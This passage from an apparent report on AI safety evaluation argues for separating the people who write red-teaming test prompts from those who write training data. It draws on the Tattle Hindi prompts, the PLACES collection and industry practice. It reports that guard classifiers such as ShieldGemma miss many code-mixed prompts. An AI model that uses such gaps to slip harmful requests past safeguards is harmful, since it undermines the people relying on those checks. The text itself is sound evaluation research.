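The project can't show how much of the difference came from having new people, because the location, training and instructions changed too. Contributors attended workshops on AI safety, and supervisors from their universities guided them every day. The researchers encouraged them to draw on their own lives, use the languages they preferred and write longer prompts. Every month the researchers also shared novel submissions to follow and repetitive ones to avoid, which could have led contributors to imitate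 the same new examples. All the contributors were students, and their training materials were in English.

Both collections also consist of prompts that produced a harmful picture, so they don't show whether the models failed more often for new writers. Rastogi and colleagues did test two text safeguards, Perspective and the guard classifier ShieldGemma, on prompts that mixed English with another language and on English translations of those prompts. Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, it missed 39% in their original form, but it also flagged some prompts only in the original form. Mixing languages changed which prompts the tools flagged much more than how many they flagged. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the translations and 4.9% of the originals, and Perspective flagged 20.9% and 20.6%.

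These were image generators, and a picture of a bad omen has no obvious equivalent in a chatbot's answer. The specific harms may therefore not carry over to refusal training, even if the method does.

### Hindi prompts from journalists and social workers

MLCommons looked for new writers because its main suppliers had used machine translation and a lay understanding of Indian culture for the Hindi version of AILuminate, which MLCommons lists as a known limitation. It commissioned about 2,000 prompts on hate and sex-related crimes from Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation that builds data sets about online abuse.

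Tattle invited social workers, journalists, psychologists and other Hindi speakers to six online workshops in September and October 2024. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) counts 23 contributors, while Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) counts 24. By Tattle's figures, these contributors wrote 852 of the prompts, or about 42%. Tattle's staff produced most of the others by turning the contributors' ideas into prompts and filling templates with slurs from existing data sets. About 100 prompts involved the language model Llama.

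MLCommons gave Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another vendor for comparison. Tattle's staff concluded that the hate prompts were translations from American English. Several expressed prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and the Hindi was too formal. The prompts about sex-related crimes were more relevant but left out many Indian practices, settings and relationships.

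This describes a shared gap, because prompts translated from American ones into Hindi leave out whatever the originals left out. But it is one competitor's informal opinion of another's work, and Tattle did not count how many prompts had each fault. MLCommons has said an analysis of the two sets is forthcoming but doesn't appear to have published one.

The contributors also changed what the prompts covered. They worked from MLCommons' hazard definitions, but Tattle let them include any act that they thought was or should be a crime in India. They added acid attacks, caste honour killings and marital rape, which is not an offence there. MLCommons generally accepts answers that give facts about a crime. The experts pointed out that some facts are illegal to seek in India, such as the sex of a fetus, so Tattle added prompts that ask for them. These prompts are only useful if the grading rules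 change as well, because otherwise a chatbot could give the illegal information and still pass.

In the first workshop on sex-related crimes, the expert contributors kept to a few topics, so Tattle handed out news reports about other crimes during the second. The contributors raised some caste-based forms of sexual violence only after long discussion. These discussions uncovered things that individuals had not thought to write down, but they also made the contributors less independent of one another. Most had worked with Tattle before, and others joined on their recommendation. Tattle acknowledges that its feminist background shaped the prompts, and some contributors wanted more trans and queer people in any future group. Replacing the writers removes the old group's habits but introduces new ones.

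### A workable procedure

A developer can find out more than these two projects did by planning the separation before anyone starts to write. First, each vendor should give every writer a permanent code and attach it to every prompt, along with the guide version and the trainer's name. If there are two vendors, each can use the same secret key to turn its writers' identity details into scrambled codes. An independent party without the key can then count the matches without learning anyone's name. The developer should check early that the codes are arriving, since Rastogi and colleagues lost more than half of Karnataka's codes.

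Next, the developer reserves some writers for the test and keeps them out of training work, as Geva and colleagues recommended in 2019. This separation is hard to maintain because developers like to train on the failures that a test finds, which turns the test writers into training writers. The developer then needs a new group of writers to test whether the fix works on other people's prompts.

The test writers also need a new guide, preferably written by someone who has not seen the sample prompts in the training guide. The labelling rules can stay the same. They could also draw up their own list of harms. For the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), run by IMDA, a Singapore government agency, experts from nine Asian countries chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. The Indian group added caste, and the South Korean group added physical appearance.

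Writers should record which language model they used for each prompt, if any, and what it did, much as AILuminate requires of its suppliers. Disclosure will work better if writers don't lose their jobs for answering honestly. Some writers will still use models secretly, so the developer should treat the records as incomplete.

Finally, the developer compares the safeguard's results on prompts by the training writers and the new writers. To avoid the uncertainty in the PLACES results, some training writers should write fresh prompts with the new guide, and some new writers should use the old one. The invented failure rates below show how this separates the effect of the writers from the effect of the guide.

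| | Training guide | New guide |
|---|---|---|
| Training writers | 3% | 9% |
| New writers | 5% | 12% |

In this example, a new guide raises the failure rate by six or seven percentage points, and new writers raise it by two or three, so the developer would learn more by paying for another guide than for another vendor. The reverse might be true in a real project.

The new prompts might just be harder. To check, the developer can run a second safeguard, trained on neither group's work, on the same four sets. If its failure rate rises by a similar amount, difficulty probably explains most of the change. The people who grade the responses should not know who wrote each prompt.

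The comparison also needs enough writers in each group. Suppose the safeguard fails on 5% of one group's prompts and 10% of the other's, with 1,000 prompts from each group and a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same writer. With 50 writers in each group, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 3.9 points, so the developer can be fairly sure the difference is real. With ten writers in each group, it is about 7.6 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

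### Samples from real use

All paid writers have to imagine what users will ask. A random sample of real conversations is a check that doesn't depend on their imagination. According to *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind combines the two approaches by trying to foresee harms and monitoring incidents involving AI systems already in use.

The sample has to be random, because a guard classifier used to pick out harmful conversations would miss the ones it fails to recognize. The people who read the sample and decide what is harmful may still overlook the same things as the annotators who labelled the training data. They should therefore be able to flag a conversation that worries them even if it fits no category.

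This works well for common problems. If 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance, as OpenAI estimated, a week of conversations from 2,000 random users would have a 95% chance of including at least one such person. To have the same chance of finding a request that one user in ten million makes, developers would need to sample about 30 million users. For rare and disastrous requests, such as those about nerve gas, developers still need people to write the prompts.

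Reading users' conversations also raises privacy problems, and a sample shows only what current users ask. It won't include people who gave up after an earlier refusal, or future attackers.

### What existing rules cover

Medical-device regulators have a principle that comes close to requiring separate writers for training and test data. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) sets out ten principles, the fourth of which is that training and test sets should be independent. Under this principle, manufacturers should consider and address "all potential sources of dependence", including patients, sites and the way they acquire the data. That wording is broad enough to cover annotators but doesn't mention them.

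Taking test data from a different hospital can incidentally separate the annotators too, because that hospital's own doctors may have labelled its scans. But if the manufacturer sends every scan to one labelling team, the same people can make the same mistakes in both the training and test sets. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox*, a legal commentary on AI devices in the United States, recommends documenting annotators' credentials, taking test data from different clinical sites and locking it away from developers. Documenting credentials does not reveal whether a test-set annotator also labelled the training data.

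IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) goes a little further by advising manufacturers to control their data suppliers and labellers. The purpose is to prevent bias and sabotage of the data, not to keep test labellers separate. However, IMDRF also wants manufacturers to record who and what created their data, and manufacturers could then easily check whether anyone worked on both the training and test sets.

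Google separates the teams that develop a model from those that test it. Its guidance for other developers describes "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the development team runs at major milestones with strictly managed data sets. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* states that specialised teams both developed and ran these tests for the image generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which covers a newer language model, states that the manual red-teamers belong to a different part of the company and give the model's developers only high-level findings. This should keep individual test prompts out of the training data.

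Google has also begun to allow outside tests whose prompts it can't see. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial with MLCommons, Singapore's AI safety institute and others. The model runs on the test prompts inside a sealed computing environment, which also hides the model's internal parameters from the evaluators. This protects strongly against leakage, but it doesn't show whether anyone who wrote the evaluators' prompts also wrote Google's training data.

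These arrangements separate the teams that commission or run the tests, but Google could follow all of them while its developers and testers bought prompts from the same contractors. Extending the rules to writers would take little work. A developer could publish the percentage of test prompts whose writers also worked on the training data, and state whether training and test writers used the same guide, without identifying anyone.

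### Scarce experts and experienced testers

Some subjects may have too few qualified people to form two groups. If a developer can find only 12 chemists with the right knowledge and security clearance, reserving half for testing would weaken both data sets.

The developer of a guard classifier can avoid this by training it four times, each time leaving out the prompts of a different three chemists and testing on those. Every chemist's prompts then help measure how the classifier performs on people whose work it hasn't seen, and the released version can train on the prompts of all 12. Training a large chatbot four times would cost too much, so its developer would have to reserve two or three chemists for the test. Neither method will reveal a request that all 12 chemists overlook.

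A related objection is that replacing experienced red-teamers with newcomers weakens a test, because newcomers find fewer failures. Redwood's experience supports this, since one of its own researchers quickly found a more serious failure than its contractors usually did.

A developer can avoid relying on beginners by keeping experienced people permanently on the testing side, and it can report their results separately from those of new writers. Newcomers' work may also be better than developers fear. In Singapore, trained annotators accepted 60% of the responses that 54 invited experts had flagged as biased, and 61% of those flagged by 308 online participants. The experts averaged about 25 accepted responses each, compared with six for the online participants, but they worked in scheduled sessions. They were also specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, not veteran red-teamers,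 so this is only weak evidence about experience.

### Money and comparability

Separation costs more, which affects who gets the work. Tattle paid its contributors 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle's bid looked expensive and that Tattle did not expect anyone to fund the same approach on a larger scale. A data worker who had started her own firm told them that new companies win contracts by quoting very low prices.

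The sums are small by the standards of AI development, though. Each contributor received about $30 per workshop, including a later bonus. If all 23 had attended all six workshops, they would have received about $4,200 in total, or roughly $2 per finished prompt. PLACES paid an average of $120–150 per person, or very roughly $3–4 per unique prompt. Neither figure includes the researchers' time, which was probably the larger expense. IMDA also found human red-teaming and annotation very resource-intensive and is looking for ways to automate them.

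A developer could limit the cost by commissioning a few hundred prompts from new writers before a major release, instead of replacing its whole test. At PLACES's rates, even 1,000 prompts would cost only a few thousand dollars in pay. Specialists in weapons or computer security would charge far more.

New writers also make it harder to compare one year's score with the next. If the failure rate rises from 4% to 7%, the safeguard may be worse or the new prompts may be harder. The developer can find out which by running last year's safeguard on this year's prompts, which takes little extra work. The developer can also keep an older, fixed test to track progress, as long as nobody treats it as evidence of how the safeguard handles new kinds of request.

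### What it asks of workers

With a permanent code, someone could compile a record of everything disturbing that a worker has written for pay. An employer who saw only the prompts might not realise that the worker had been following instructions. A vendor could also use the codes to rank workers or exclude those who complain.

For most of the comparison, the developer has to know that two prompts came from the same writer, but not who the writer is. Vendors can keep the record linking codes to real names, limit who sees it, and delete it once the project's accounts and checks are finished. A writer's code should be different for each client unless the client is checking for overlap. Small groups need extra care, because a code can identify the only Yoruba-speaking chemist on a project even without a name. Some people would rather be named. Tattle's report names its experts, and one contributor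 asked that everyone receive credit for their work.

Workers could lose income if test work disqualifies them from training projects, especially since many already move between vendors to fill gaps in their work. They will have a reason to hide their earlier work unless the developer pays them for accepting the restriction.

Recruiting new groups also exposes more people to upsetting material. The PLACES project paid for a mental health counsellor in Punjab, and about 39% of the students there used the service. Tattle's contributors found the workshops on sex-related crimes particularly hard, partly because Tattle held all three within 12 days.
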